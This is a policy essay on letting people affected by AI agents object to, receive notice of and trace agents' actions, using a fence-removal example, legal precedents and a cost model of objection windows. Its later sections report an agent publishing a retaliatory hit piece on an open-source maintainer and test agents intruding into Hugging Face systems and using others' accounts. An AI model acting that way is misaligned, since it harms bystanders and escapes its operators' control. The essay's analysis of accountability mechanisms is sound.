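Some people have abused takedown requests. In 2019 YouTube sued Christopher Brady, alleging that he had sent false takedown notices against people who made Minecraft videos and then demanded money from them. He settled for $25,000 and apologised. In 2023 Google sued two men, alleging that they had used at least 65 accounts to get competitors' pages removed from its search results and had targeted more than 117,000 web addresses.

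Even an honest dispute can do harm when timing matters. In October 2008, about three weeks before the election, John McCain's presidential campaign complained to YouTube that copyright notices had led to the removal of some of its videos. The campaign pointed out that the waiting period before restoration was a large part of the time it had left.

The premise that unjustified pauses do little harm is therefore false in general. It may still hold for a particular kind of action if the pause is short and someone reviews the objection, but copyright takedowns have neither safeguard. The property manager would also respond faster than most people who post videos, because he has a crew waiting. But objections to agents could become as automated as copyright notices, since an agent can write objections as easily as it books contractors.

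### Discouraging abusive objections

Objectors could be required to make a sworn statement. This takes an honest person almost no effort, but the statement has to cover the facts the objection depends on. In a copyright takedown notice, the sender swears under penalty of perjury only that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, which can be true even if they are wrong about the infringement. If a neighbour objects because he believes a fence is his, he should swear to that belief and give his reasons. A sworn statement won't prevent sincere mistakes, which are probably more common than lies.

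Requiring a deposit discourages weak objections. US federal courts use deposits for preliminary injunctions, which are orders that stop someone from acting before trial. Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the person who asks for one must normally provide security to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If the neighbour had to deposit the $150 rescheduling fee, he would be less likely to object out of spite. But deposits also favour people with money. A rival firm might willingly pay $150 to disrupt a competitor, while a pensioner with a good claim to the fence might not be able to afford it.

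Rate limits, such as one pause per person for each action, prevent someone from raising the same objection repeatedly. They work only if the system can tell people apart, as the 65 accounts in Google's complaint suggest. An identity check would help, and for a boundary dispute it could be as simple as confirming that the objector lives next door.

Copyright law's penalties for deliberately abusive takedown notices have been weak. Section 512(f) makes a sender liable for damages only if they knowingly misrepresent something material. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a federal appeals court held that a sender must consider fair use before demanding removal, but that a sincere belief that the use isn't fair is enough, even if it is unreasonable. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, won about $25,000 in 2015 over a notice that had removed a student journalist's post, but the sender never appeared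 in court.

Requiring stronger proof for longer pauses should probably be the main safeguard, because the evidence required then rises with the disruption a pause can cause. Federal courts do this. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if a sworn account shows that immediate and irreparable harm is likely, but the order normally expires within 14 days. A preliminary injunction can last until the trial, but applicants must notify the other side and show that they are likely to win. In the fence example, the neighbour's statement that he put up the fence himself could be enough to hold off the crew until somebody checks. For a longer pause, he should have to produce a deed, a receipt or a dated photograph.

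For most agents, it would probably be enough to let each person trigger one short pause by signing a statement, and then require them to provide evidence. Deposits are better reserved for people who have already lost an objection to the same job, and the reviewer should be able to waive them.

### Who should have which power

The more an objection can do, the fewer people should be able to make it. Reading a message takes a minute or two, so many people can have the right to be heard. Pausing an agent burdens others, so that power should be limited to people more closely connected to the action.

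| Objector | Right to be heard | Power to pause | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour who says the fence is his | Yes | Yes | Only if the fence proves to be his |
| Passer-by who likes the fence | Yes, briefly | No | No |
| Rival contractor | Only on facts he can supply | No | No |
| Debtor contacted by a debt-collection agent | Yes | Yes, until the collector verifies the debt | Over further contact, but not over the debt |
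| Subject of a journalist's research | Yes, normally before publication | No | No |
| The public, each person slightly affected | Through a group or regulator | Through a regulator | No |
| Group acting for people who don't know they are affected | Yes | Yes, if it can identify the people and the harm | No |

Excluding the passer-by is harder than it looks. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the US Supreme Court accepted that damage to a landscape can be an injury, provided that the people who sue are among those who suffer it. A woman who enjoys the old fence on her daily walk might claim such an injury. But standing would only get her a hearing, and she would still have to persuade a judge to stop the work. It would be unreasonable to let her objection hold up the crew automatically. The same is true of a tenant who merely likes the fence, unless the lease promises an enclosed garden.

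The rival contractor wants a competitor to lose the job, and Mill thought nobody had a right to be protected from that kind of loss. But the rival may know something important. If he says that a gas pipe runs under the fence, the agent should have someone check before the crew digs, because the information justifies that precaution whoever supplies it. The agent should do the same if it finds the pipe on a map.

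US law lets people pause debt collection, even though almost every debtor would like the collector to wait. Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, someone who disputes a debt in writing within 30 days of receiving the collector's notice can make the collector stop until it has sent verification. The Act also lets people tell a collector to stop contacting them, with narrow exceptions, but this doesn't change what they owe. The pause for verification is tolerable because the collector can end it by producing evidence it ought to have anyway. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that collects debts, which should be able to send the records easily.

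When an agent works for a journalist, the person who most wants to object may be the one the public most needs to hear about. Max Mosley, a former head of world motor sport, asked the European Court of Human Rights to require newspapers to warn people before exposing their private lives, so that they could seek an injunction. The court refused in 2011, partly because such a duty could deter serious journalism. An agent that searches company registers for a reporter should not have to stop because a politician objects, but he would have a much stronger objection if it tried to log in to his email. Standing therefore has to depend on the action and the interest it affects.

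Individual objections work poorly against small harms spread over many people. Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations, which raises the price of dinner for everybody else. No single diner loses enough to justify pausing a booking, and if every diner could pause one, no agent would get a table. A regulator or consumer group can add up the losses and challenge the practice.

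A group can also speak for people who don't know they are affected. Missouri released a new algorithm for deciding who qualified for Medicaid care and invited public comment before using it. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, legal-aid groups and a formal audit found systematic errors, and the state delayed the change. Later losses of coverage were less severe than first projected. Few of the people at risk could have tested the algorithm themselves. However, self-appointed groups might stop actions that the people concerned would welcome. Asking a group to say whom it represents and what harm it expects partly guards against this.

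### Who contests AI in practice

The same study examined 43 disputes in which somebody made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. It sorted the challengers into affected individuals, public-interest groups, professional and labour bodies, and regulators. Its table of cases lists public-interest groups in about 70% of the disputes and affected individuals in about 60%, but individuals acted without any of the others in just two. The Air Canada passenger brought one of these. The other was brought by a customer who sued McDonald's for allegedly collecting voiceprints at a drive-through, and that case ended without substantive change.

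In about 40% of the disputes, the table lists no affected individual. A rule that only the person harmed may object would have shut out every challenger in those cases. The proportions do not represent disputes in general, because the researchers chose well-documented cases for their variety, and a customer who quickly gets a refund leaves little public record. But organised groups clearly do much of the contesting in disputes large enough to attract attention.

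The researchers also found that people struggle to contest harm that hasn't happened yet, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to object before an agent acts. Their examples include a facial-recognition system in the São Paulo metro and Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. But those disputes also threatened large investments, which may have made the decisions harder to contest. In 2020, Stanford's hospital faced protests over an algorithm that left front-line staff out of the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations, and dropped it within days. There the harm was plain, the responsible organisation was obvious, and staff could allocate the doses by hand. The fence dispute is more like Stanford's, since the manager can simply choose another date.

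### Emergency responders and driverless cars

California goes further than a pause and lets one group of outsiders direct a machine. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive himself. A power to halt the cars would not have helped that night, because they had already stopped and were in the way.

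Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which the legislature passed in 2024, took effect on 1 July 2026. According to FindLaw's text, it covers "emergency response officials", who include dispatchers, police officers and first responders. The company must answer their calls within 30 seconds, whether they use a dedicated telephone line or a voice link in the car. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. If a car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it in an emergency.

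Officials can also send a message that closes an area to driverless cars. The company must instruct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, though the cars may take longer to get out. The official has to state how long the closure will last, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and can extend it if necessary. Nobody reviews the message first. That is easier to accept here than for copyright notices, because the officials are identifiable, have public duties and gain nothing from a false alarm.

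The rules let the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate an area closure, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. It can now also limit the number of cars, their hours or the roads they use. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV barred Waymo's cars from state freeways on 17 November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents.

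Another law, SB 1246, signed by the governor on 30 September 2026, deals with autonomous cars that stay in the way. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, lists penalties for blocking an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes, a guaranteed on-site contact for first responders, and more reporting of how quickly companies respond. Fines can reach $10,000, and the requirements for stronger operator support start in 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

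It is too early to tell how well the officials' powers work. On 9 July 2026, Moon reported that the federal road-safety regulator had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders (*NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). California's rules had been in force for just over a week, so the finding mostly reflects what happened without them. The response times that companies will have to report under SB 1246 should be better evidence.

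Other people on the street have no comparable power. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can write a notice of noncompliance, but the officer leaves it in the car and relies on the company to forward it to the DMV, normally within 72 hours. According to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no set penalty and the police may have no way to confirm that it arrived. A resident whose street is blocked can call 911 and hope that a dispatcher acts on the call. In 2023, activists in San Francisco used a quicker method, immobilising the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. They didn't need standing or proof to do this, and each car was left stopped in the road.

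## Telling affected people what an agent is about to do

The neighbour can pause the fence job only if he hears about it in time, so he depends on notice. Notice is information that reaches an affected party about a pending or completed action.

### What a usable notice contains

A usable notice lets a stranger decide whether to object, and then do so, without help from the principal's side. It must describe the action by its effect on the reader, such as "we plan to remove the fence between our gardens" rather than "contractor booking confirmed". It must give the time of the action and, if different, the last moment an objection can still stop it. It must also name a person or organisation that is responsible for the action and can cancel it, and include an identifier, such as a reference number, so that whoever takes the call can find the right job. Finally, it must explain how to object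 and what happens next.

The agent's Tuesday letter to the tenants fails this test. If a tenant showed it to the neighbour, he would learn when the noise starts, but not that the manager thinks he owns the fence, or whom to call if that is wrong.

### A legal model: background reports on job applicants

US law has required this kind of notice for decades. Employers often pay a company to compile a report on an applicant's criminal record or credit history, and these reports contain mistakes. Guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sets out what the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires of the employer.

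Before ordering a report, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it may use one, and get written permission. If the employer intends to reject the applicant even partly because of the report, it must first send a copy of the report and a summary of the applicant's rights. After the rejection, it must send another notice that names the reporting company, states that this company did not make the decision, and describes the applicant's right to dispute the report. The same steps apply to dismissals and refused promotions.

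The employer has to send the evidence but does not have to explain its reasoning. An applicant who sees somebody else's conviction in the report can point that out without knowing how the employer weighs convictions. An agent's notice should likewise include the main fact behind the action, such as the ownership entry in the manager's file, if the recipient might be able to correct it.

The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* requires the employer to send the report "before taking any adverse action" but sets no minimum wait. According to the lawyers' network Primerus, the FTC has suggested that five business days may be reasonable. The University System of Georgia's *FCRA* sample letter makes the rejection final if the applicant doesn't reply within that time. The law firm Littler describes a case in which an employer wrote to an applicant for a security guard's job on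 27 October 2014, giving him five days to dispute the report, but sent the rejection on 30 October. A federal district court held the employer to its promise.

Even five business days may be too few, because the reporting company normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. SHRM's *Can You Dispute a Background Check?* points out that the employer does not have to pause hiring in the meantime. An applicant who proves in the third week that the report was wrong may therefore find that somebody else has the job. Only the employer can keep the job open, so applicants have good reason to follow an FTC leaflet's advice to tell the employer about a mistake as well as the reporting company.

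The right is also narrow. A federal appeals court decided in 2022 that the Act gives applicants no right to explain an accurate report (Maurer, 2022, *Court Rules Job Applicants Don't Have Right to Explain Accurate Background Checks*). Under a similar rule, the neighbour could correct the manager's file but could not ask for another month to move his climbing plant.

It is hard to tell how many applicants use the notice. Some evidence comes from rental housing, where landlords must notify applicants they turn down because of a screening report. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that many landlords don't do so consistently, which can leave renters unaware that a report exists. According to NLIHC's *CFPB Releases Joint Reports on Problems in Tenant Background Screenings* (2022), the CFPB based its findings on more than 24,000 complaints and focus groups with 44 renters.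 People who complain are not a representative sample, so the findings don't show how often landlords fail to send the notice. They also don't show what renters do when they receive one. Landlords probably fail to send notices because they gain nothing by it, and renters who never get one don't know to complain.

Agents could give notice more reliably than landlords, who can forget to send a letter. The software company could prevent its agent from booking demolition work on a boundary until it has a record that the notice was sent.

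One exception in the Act would be a bad model for agents. For certain transport jobs, an employer can reject an applicant first and notify them within three business days, if the applicant has dealt with the employer only by mail, telephone or computer. Agents do nearly everything remotely, so an exception like this would cover almost all of their actions.

### Finding the people to notify

An employer knows whom to notify because the report is about one named person. An agent often has to work out whom to notify, which is much easier in some cases than in others.

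If the agent is about to send a message or a payment, the action includes the recipient's address. If it is about to change a shared record, such as a joint calendar or a jointly owned account, the system usually lists the other people with rights over it. The people affected by a document are harder to identify and reach. An agent can pick out the names in a contract, but it may not know which John Smith the contract means or how to contact him. It will also miss people the document affects but doesn't name, such as a tenant whose landlord is selling the building.

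Physical neighbours don't appear in the task's data. To find them, the agent has to recognise that "the eastern edge of the garden" is a boundary, look up what lies on the other side, and get an address from a map or the land register. The registered owner may live abroad and let the house, so it makes sense to address the letter to both the owner and the occupier.

Agents will make their worst mistakes when the same error keeps them from seeing both the harm and the person harmed. Suppose the manager's file wrongly shows that a job touches nobody else's property. An agent that notifies only the people whose property it expects to touch won't notify the neighbour. Asking the agent to think harder about who might be affected won't reliably fix this.

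Fixed rules for types of action are safer. A rule such as "Before any work on a boundary, notify the people on the other side" applies even if the agent has no doubts about the file. England's Party Wall Act sets such a rule for shared walls. A software company could write similar rules for closing a joint account, deleting a shared folder or cutting off a building's water. These rules will produce some pointless letters, and they won't cover kinds of harm that nobody anticipated. They also can't help when an action affects thousands of people slightly, as when bots buy up restaurant reservations. Notifying a regulator or consumer group is more practical in that case.

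### Ways of delivering notice

If the agent has an address for the person, the obvious choice is to send a message. An entry in a Sent folder shows only that the message left, though the AI Village's agents treated it as proof of success. The neighbour might mistake an email from an unknown company for spam, and a letter posted on Monday might not arrive until Thursday. If the stakes are high and nobody acknowledges the message, the agent should try another route or ask the principal to knock on the door.

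A label on the object reaches people whom the agent has failed to identify. For the fence, that means a weatherproof sign facing the neighbour's garden, like the notices that councils put up near proposed building work. For a shared folder, it means a banner giving the date when an agent will delete it. Labels work when the affected people are likely to look at the object before the agent acts. They are useless for an unwanted email, because the recipient first sees the label when the email arrives.

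Public registers of pending actions are an old idea. Churches still announce some weddings in advance and ask whether anyone knows a reason why the couple may not marry, which works in a small parish where people listen. Few people would check a register of everything that agents were about to do in their city, though journalists and residents' groups might search it for patterns. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), a bank had used a newspaper to notify the beneficiaries of a pooled trust fund. The US Supreme Court accepted this for people the bank couldn't reasonably find, but not for those whose addresses it had. The same rule would suit agents, with letters sent to affected people whose addresses are known and a register used alone only for those who can't reasonably be found.

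The software company could also publish pending actions at an endpoint, a web address that other programs can query. The neighbour's own agent could check every morning whether anyone was planning work next to his house, and alert him only if the answer mattered. This could make large numbers of notices manageable, but it requires a common format and helps only people who have an agent. Anyone could query the endpoint, including burglars who want to know when a garden will have no fence.

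For most physical and financial actions, a direct message should come first, with a label where there is something to attach it to.

### When notice does harm

Notice reveals the principal's plans, which the principal sometimes has good reason to keep private. Suppose a woman is leaving a violent husband and asks an agent to pay a deposit on a flat from their joint account. If the agent had to notify every co-owner before a large payment, he would learn that she is going and perhaps where. A company quietly buying land also has reason for secrecy, because it would pay far more if the sellers knew. Notice rules therefore can't depend only on whose name is on a record. The husband may have a claim to some of the money, but a court can settle that later, whereas nothing can make up for telling him where she is.

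The notice can also expose people unnecessarily. The neighbour doesn't need to know what the contractor charges or which tenants complained about the old fence, so the agent should leave both out.

People stop reading notices when they get too many. If one in 50 of the agent's roughly 2,800 actions affected the neighbour and the agent reported each one, he would get 56 messages about a single fence. Frequent warnings have caused this problem in hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs and colleagues of studies of prescribing software, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of those alerts were probably worth ignoring, but people who routinely dismiss warnings will dismiss a few that matter. One notice per outcome is a better rule than one per action. The neighbour should get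 one letter about the removal, and another only if the date or the extent of the work changes.

Some people will use a warning to evade a lawful action. For example, someone who has stolen tools from the block may hide them if the agent announces that it is collecting evidence. The law on background reports has an exception for this problem. The head of a US government agency conducting a national security investigation can withhold the advance copy of a report by finding in writing that there is reason to believe sending it would lead to one of several listed harms, such as flight from prosecution or the destruction of evidence. Once the investigation ends or the reason no longer applies, the agency must send the report and tell the person about any adverse action based on it.

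Private principals could follow the same pattern. A person would record a specific reason for withholding notice, and the agent would send the notice as soon as that reason lapsed. Expecting someone to object cannot justify withholding notice, because the manager could then avoid notifying the neighbour in the cases where notice matters. If the secret action would take someone's property, the principal should have to go to court first.

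### The notice for the fence

None of these reasons for secrecy applies to the fence. The agent could write to the neighbour on Monday, before it books the contractor:

A notice to the owner and the occupier of 14 Mill Road could read: "We plan to remove the wooden fence between your garden and Mill Court, starting no earlier than 8 a.m. this Thursday. Our records list the fence as belonging to Mill Court. If you believe that it is yours, or partly yours, you can object before work starts by calling Daniel Keane, the property manager, on 555-0142, or by leaving a signed note at the Mill Court office. It is easiest for us to change the date if we hear from you by 5 p.m. on Wednesday. Please give the reference MC-207 and say why you think the fence is yours. You don't need to send documents yet. Mr Keane can stop the work, and will hold it while somebody checks who owns the fence. An AI agent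 run by Harrow Lane Software is making the arrangements for Mr Keane, but you do not have to deal with it."

On Monday the agent can't yet give an exact date for the removal, because it won't set one until Wednesday morning. By writing "no earlier than" a given date, it can notify the neighbour before the manager has spent any money. How long the neighbour should have to answer is harder to decide, but he clearly gains from hearing on Monday rather than Wednesday.

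The agent can't put a letter through a door, so it would have to ask the manager or pay someone to do it, and get a photograph of the copy tied to the fence. The manager might find this a nuisance, but it would take him about ten minutes and might make him consider who owns the fence.

The letter mentions the AI agent last because the neighbour mostly needs a person who can stop the work. It names the software company in case Mr Keane doesn't answer.

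### Two agents that nobody could trace

The letter is useful because it gives the manager's name and telephone number. In two cases from 2026, the people an agent had harmed did not know who was running it.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to change the code. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands the change. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February.

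Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reported that he could contact the agent that had attacked him but not its operator. The agent replied and apologised, but did not take the attack down. It used OpenClaw, free software that people can run on their own computers without identifying themselves. Shambaugh publicly asked whoever had deployed the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and asked anyone unsure whether it was theirs to check. In a follow-up post, he reported that the agent was still active and that nobody had claimed it.

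The operator came forward about six days after the attack but remained anonymous. According to the operator's unverified account, the agent had been passing messages on all along. When it mentioned comments on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported negative feedback on the code request, where it had posted a link to the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. So an objection probably did reach the operator, who had no need to respond because nobody knew who they were. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account was no longer active by the time he wrote about this. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reported that the operator was deleting the machine the agent ran on.

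The companies that make the underlying models could not easily have found the operator either, because the agent switched between several companies' models. Even after the operator's message, Shambaugh saw only a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without direction. He thought there was a 20% chance that the operator had directed it and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

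The other case is the intrusion into Hugging Face in July. Advance notice was never possible, but the days that followed show how long it can take to connect an agent with its operator, even when both sides are large companies with security teams. The dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's announcement (2026) and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

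| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents running on OpenAI's models are active inside Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has informed law enforcement. It does not know which model was involved. |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 | An internal alert shows OpenAI that models in a test are behaving unexpectedly. Nothing yet links this to Hugging Face. |
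| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored, and gets in touch. The two companies realise that they may be investigating the same incident. |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly identifies its models as responsible. |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* puts OpenAI's announcement five days after the disclosure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the delay at roughly ten days from the intrusion.

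OpenAI could have contacted Hugging Face at any time, and did so on 17 July without knowing that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had nobody to contact except the police. Its evidence included more than 17,000 recorded events and, according to OpenAI, the name of an OpenAI server, but the companies made the connection only when they compared their findings. Other victims could wait longer to find out, since on 28 July OpenAI was still reviewing its models' activity and notifying the owners of other services where the models had used people's accounts.

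### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a code that links a running agent to whoever is responsible for it. A car's number plate works the same way. A pedestrian can report a dangerous driver without knowing who they are, and the driver's name stays private unless the authorities need it.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, partly so that people know whom to contact when one malfunctions. The model's name isn't enough, since it led some people to blame Anthropic for the AI Village's emails. A useful identifier leads people to the operator, and it should be paired with a reference for the particular action, since one agent may be arranging many jobs at once.

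An identifier also has to be hard to forge. Anybody could have claimed to be MJ Rathbun's operator, so Shambaugh asked claimants to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Digital signatures automate this kind of check. The operator keeps a private key, publishes the matching public key on its website, and has the agent sign each request. Anyone who receives a request can use the public key to confirm that it came from that operator.

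Several groups are developing standards for identifying agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, set up a working group in 2025 on signed requests from bots and agents, and its main documents were still drafts in early 2026. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, has each agent publish a "card" listing its provider and skills. South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed adding credentials to existing login systems to show which person an agent acts for and what that person has allowed. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on agent standards and asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents.

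These efforts mostly serve websites and businesses that have to decide whether to let an agent in. They would help a shop recognise a customer's agent, but the neighbour receives no web request to check. An Agent2Agent card describes what an agent can do for a client and has no field for objections. Outsiders would also need a contact point. An operator could publish a file saying where to send objections about its agents, much as websites use the standard file security.txt to list whom to tell about a security flaw.

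Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That is only part of what affected people need to know. Shambaugh already knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent, but he needed to know whose it was. He has called for rules that make agents traceable to their owners, and for platforms to enforce those rules.

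Identifiers won't stop an operator determined to hide, and an agent that has broken out of its test environment may not be using the connection on which its operator signs requests. They would help most with the many agents whose operators are careless but not malicious. GitHub, for example, could require anyone who runs an agent there to register a working address, and could forward complaints to it without revealing the operator's name. Shambaugh was willing to deal with an anonymous operator, so this would have given him on the first day what he waited six days for. GitHub would also have to suspend the account if the operator ignored the complaints, because the operator in his case apparently knew about the attack and let the agent carry on.

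## How long to hold an action open to objection

The letter to 14 Mill Road gives the neighbour almost three days to object. That length comes from the manager's timetable and may be too short or too long. A longer objection window lets more people object in time but delays the many actions that nobody has reason to object to.

### A simple model

A formula makes this trade-off explicit. Let q be the chance that the action is wrongful, H the harm if it is, and r the share of that harm that someone can undo later. F(t) is the chance that a wronged person has objected by time t, and c is the cost of each hour's delay. A window of t hours is then worth

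q(1 − r)H × F(t) − ct.

The first part is the permanent harm that the window can be expected to prevent, assuming that every correct objection succeeds.

The figures for the fence are invented. Suppose that 5% of such jobs are on someone else's fence, that each of these does $2,000 of harm, a fifth of which can be undone, and that waiting costs $1 an hour. Suppose also that wronged neighbours take 12 hours on average to object, with F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/12). A window of t hours is then worth 80 × F(t) − t dollars.

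Waiting is worthwhile as long as another hour prevents more than $1 of expected harm. Waiting prevents $6.67 of harm an hour at first, and this rate falls to $1 after 12 × ln(80/12) hours, or about 23 hours. By then 85% of wronged neighbours have objected, and the window is worth about $45 per job. A window of 12 or 36 hours would keep at least 85% of that value, so the exact length isn't critical.

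| Change to the example | Best window | Value per job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 hours | $45 |
| Harm of $4,000 | 31 hours | $117 |
| 1% of jobs are wrongful | 3.5 hours | Under $1 |
| Delay costs $5 an hour | 3.5 hours | $3 |
| 95% of the harm can be undone | None | – |
| People take 1 hour on average to object | 4.4 hours | $75 |
| People take 48 hours on average to object | 25 hours | $7 |
| Half of wronged people never object | 14 hours | $14 |

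If 95% of the harm can be undone, as with a refundable deposit, the expected permanent loss is $5. The first hour of waiting would cost $1 and prevent about 40 cents of that loss, and later hours would be even less worthwhile. The agent should pay such a deposit at once, provided that the contractor will refund it.

As the last row of the table shows, the recommended window is shorter if half of the wronged neighbours never see the letter. If fewer than 15% would ever object, the recommendation is not to wait at all. Shortening the wait is reasonable, because waiting for an answer that won't come achieves nothing. But a low response rate doesn't make the fence any less likely to belong to the man next door, so he needs some other protection, such as a check of the deeds.

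The formula also adds up losses that fall on different people. The manager bears the delay and the neighbour suffers the harm, so a manager who considered only his own losses would choose no window. The software company or the law should therefore set the minimum window.

Mistaken objections add a further cost. Let m be the chance that someone objects to a rightful job, and d the cost of stopping to check. If mistaken objections arrive at the same pace as correct ones, the window is worth

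[q(1 − r)H − (1 − q)md] × F(t) − ct.

If 10% of rightful jobs receive a mistaken objection and each mistaken objection costs $150, the best window shortens only slightly, to about 20 hours, and is worth $33. No window is worthwhile once nearly half of rightful jobs receive a mistaken objection.

Automated objections would arrive within minutes, so they would do the same harm however long the window was, and the best length would still be 23 hours. Identity checks or deposits would be a better response to a flood of them than a shorter window, which would shut out honest neighbours and still let the bots through.

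### Ordering the work so that waiting costs little

Time allowed for objections counts as delay only if it postpones the job. The crew isn't coming until Thursday, and the manager can make changes without charge until 5 p.m. on Wednesday. If the agent delivers the letter at 9 a.m. on Monday, neighbours have 56 hours to object with no delay to the job. On the model's assumptions, 99% of wronged neighbours would object in that time. If the agent instead sends the letter when it schedules the removal, at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, they have only eight hours, and about 49% would object.

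An agent can avoid delaying most of its work if it sorts its actions by how reversible they are. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an agent get its principal's explicit approval before irreversible or high-value transactions. A calendar entry in the manager's own system is easy to restore, but the agent should have the contractor's refund terms in writing before it treats the deposit as reversible.

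The agent should put the irreversible steps last. On Monday it could send the notice, collect quotes, ask the contractor to pencil in Thursday, and draft the letter to the tenants. It would confirm the booking and pay the deposit on Wednesday afternoon, when most objections would already have arrived. The manager would have little money at stake when he hears from the neighbour. The contractor might give the slot to someone else in the meantime, which is a real drawback, though probably a small one for a fence. The boiler repair doesn't depend on the fence and can go ahead.

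Making an action easier to reverse can also shorten the time it needs to be held open to objection. Suppose the crew unscrewed the panels and stored them for two weeks instead of breaking them up. If that raised the recoverable share of the harm from 20% to 70%, the best objection window would fall from 23 hours to 11.

Steps that look reversible one at a time may not be reversible together. An agent might delete a shared folder because a backup exists, and a day later delete the backup to save space. The agent has to judge whether each step is reversible given what its earlier steps have left in place.

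### When nobody objects

If nobody objects before the window closes, the agent goes ahead. Its designers could take the neighbour's silence as evidence that the fence isn't his or as consent to removing it, but the second interpretation is much harder to justify.

How strongly silence suggests that an action is acceptable depends on whether the notice reached the people affected and whether they would respond to it. Before the letter, there is a 5% chance that the job is wrongful. If every wronged neighbour would eventually object, 23 hours of silence lowers that chance to about 0.8%. If half of them would never respond, the chance falls only to 2.9%. If the letter went to the wrong house, the chance stays at 5%.

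Courts are generally reluctant to treat silence as consent to a contract. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard nothing more. An English court held that there was no contract, even though the nephew had meant to sell. The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), allowed that silence can be consent, as when a chairman proposes a new meeting time, asks for objections and hears none. But he required that people know their consent is at issue and how long they have to object, have a reasonable and easy way to do so, and not suffer badly for it.

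A good notice could meet most of these conditions. But people who join a committee accept its procedures, whereas the neighbour never agreed that he could lose his fence by ignoring a stranger's letter. His silence should allow the agent to stop waiting, but he should keep his right to compensation if the fence turns out to be his.

Some people are silent because they can't object. An eight-hour window that opens at 10 p.m. closes while most people are asleep, so short windows should count only daytime hours. For someone who is in hospital or offline, the window should start when they acknowledge the notice. A person who never answers could then block the job indefinitely, so the manager should be able to go ahead after a few days if he has confirmed the ownership in another way. A person who reads little English may mistake the letter for advertising. An agent can translate it at almost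 no cost, and a drawing of the fence with a date beside it would help when the agent doesn't know which language to use.

A longer window for objections doesn't help people who don't know they are affected. The neighbour's sister may own half the house and live abroad, and if nobody tells her about the letter, waiting a month would protect her no better than waiting an hour. If an agent has received no acknowledgement of its notice, it should have to find positive evidence that an irreversible action is rightful before taking it.

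### Optimistic blockchains

Some blockchain systems already use objection windows. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and Ethereum is one of the largest. Systems called optimistic rollups reduce the load on Ethereum by processing transactions elsewhere and reporting the results back. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey, describes their principle as "innocent until proven guilty," meaning that Ethereum accepts a reported result unless someone proves it wrong within a set period.

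Arbitrum One is such a rollup. According to Arbitrum's documentation, a computer called a validator posts a claim about the latest results, backed by a deposit, roughly every hour. Anyone can check the claim against public data and has about seven days to dispute it. If nobody does, Ethereum confirms the claim and releases any withdrawals that depend on it. If someone posts a rival claim, the two sides narrow their disagreement in rounds to a single step of computation, which Ethereum then runs to determine which claim is correct. The dispute can take another seven days, so confirmation can take up to 14 days if the challenge comes at the last minute.

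The wait applies mainly to withdrawals to Ethereum, which take days. Transactions within the rollup usually confirm quickly, so people can go on trading. An agent follows the same design if it continues reversible work and delays only irreversible steps, such as a demolition.

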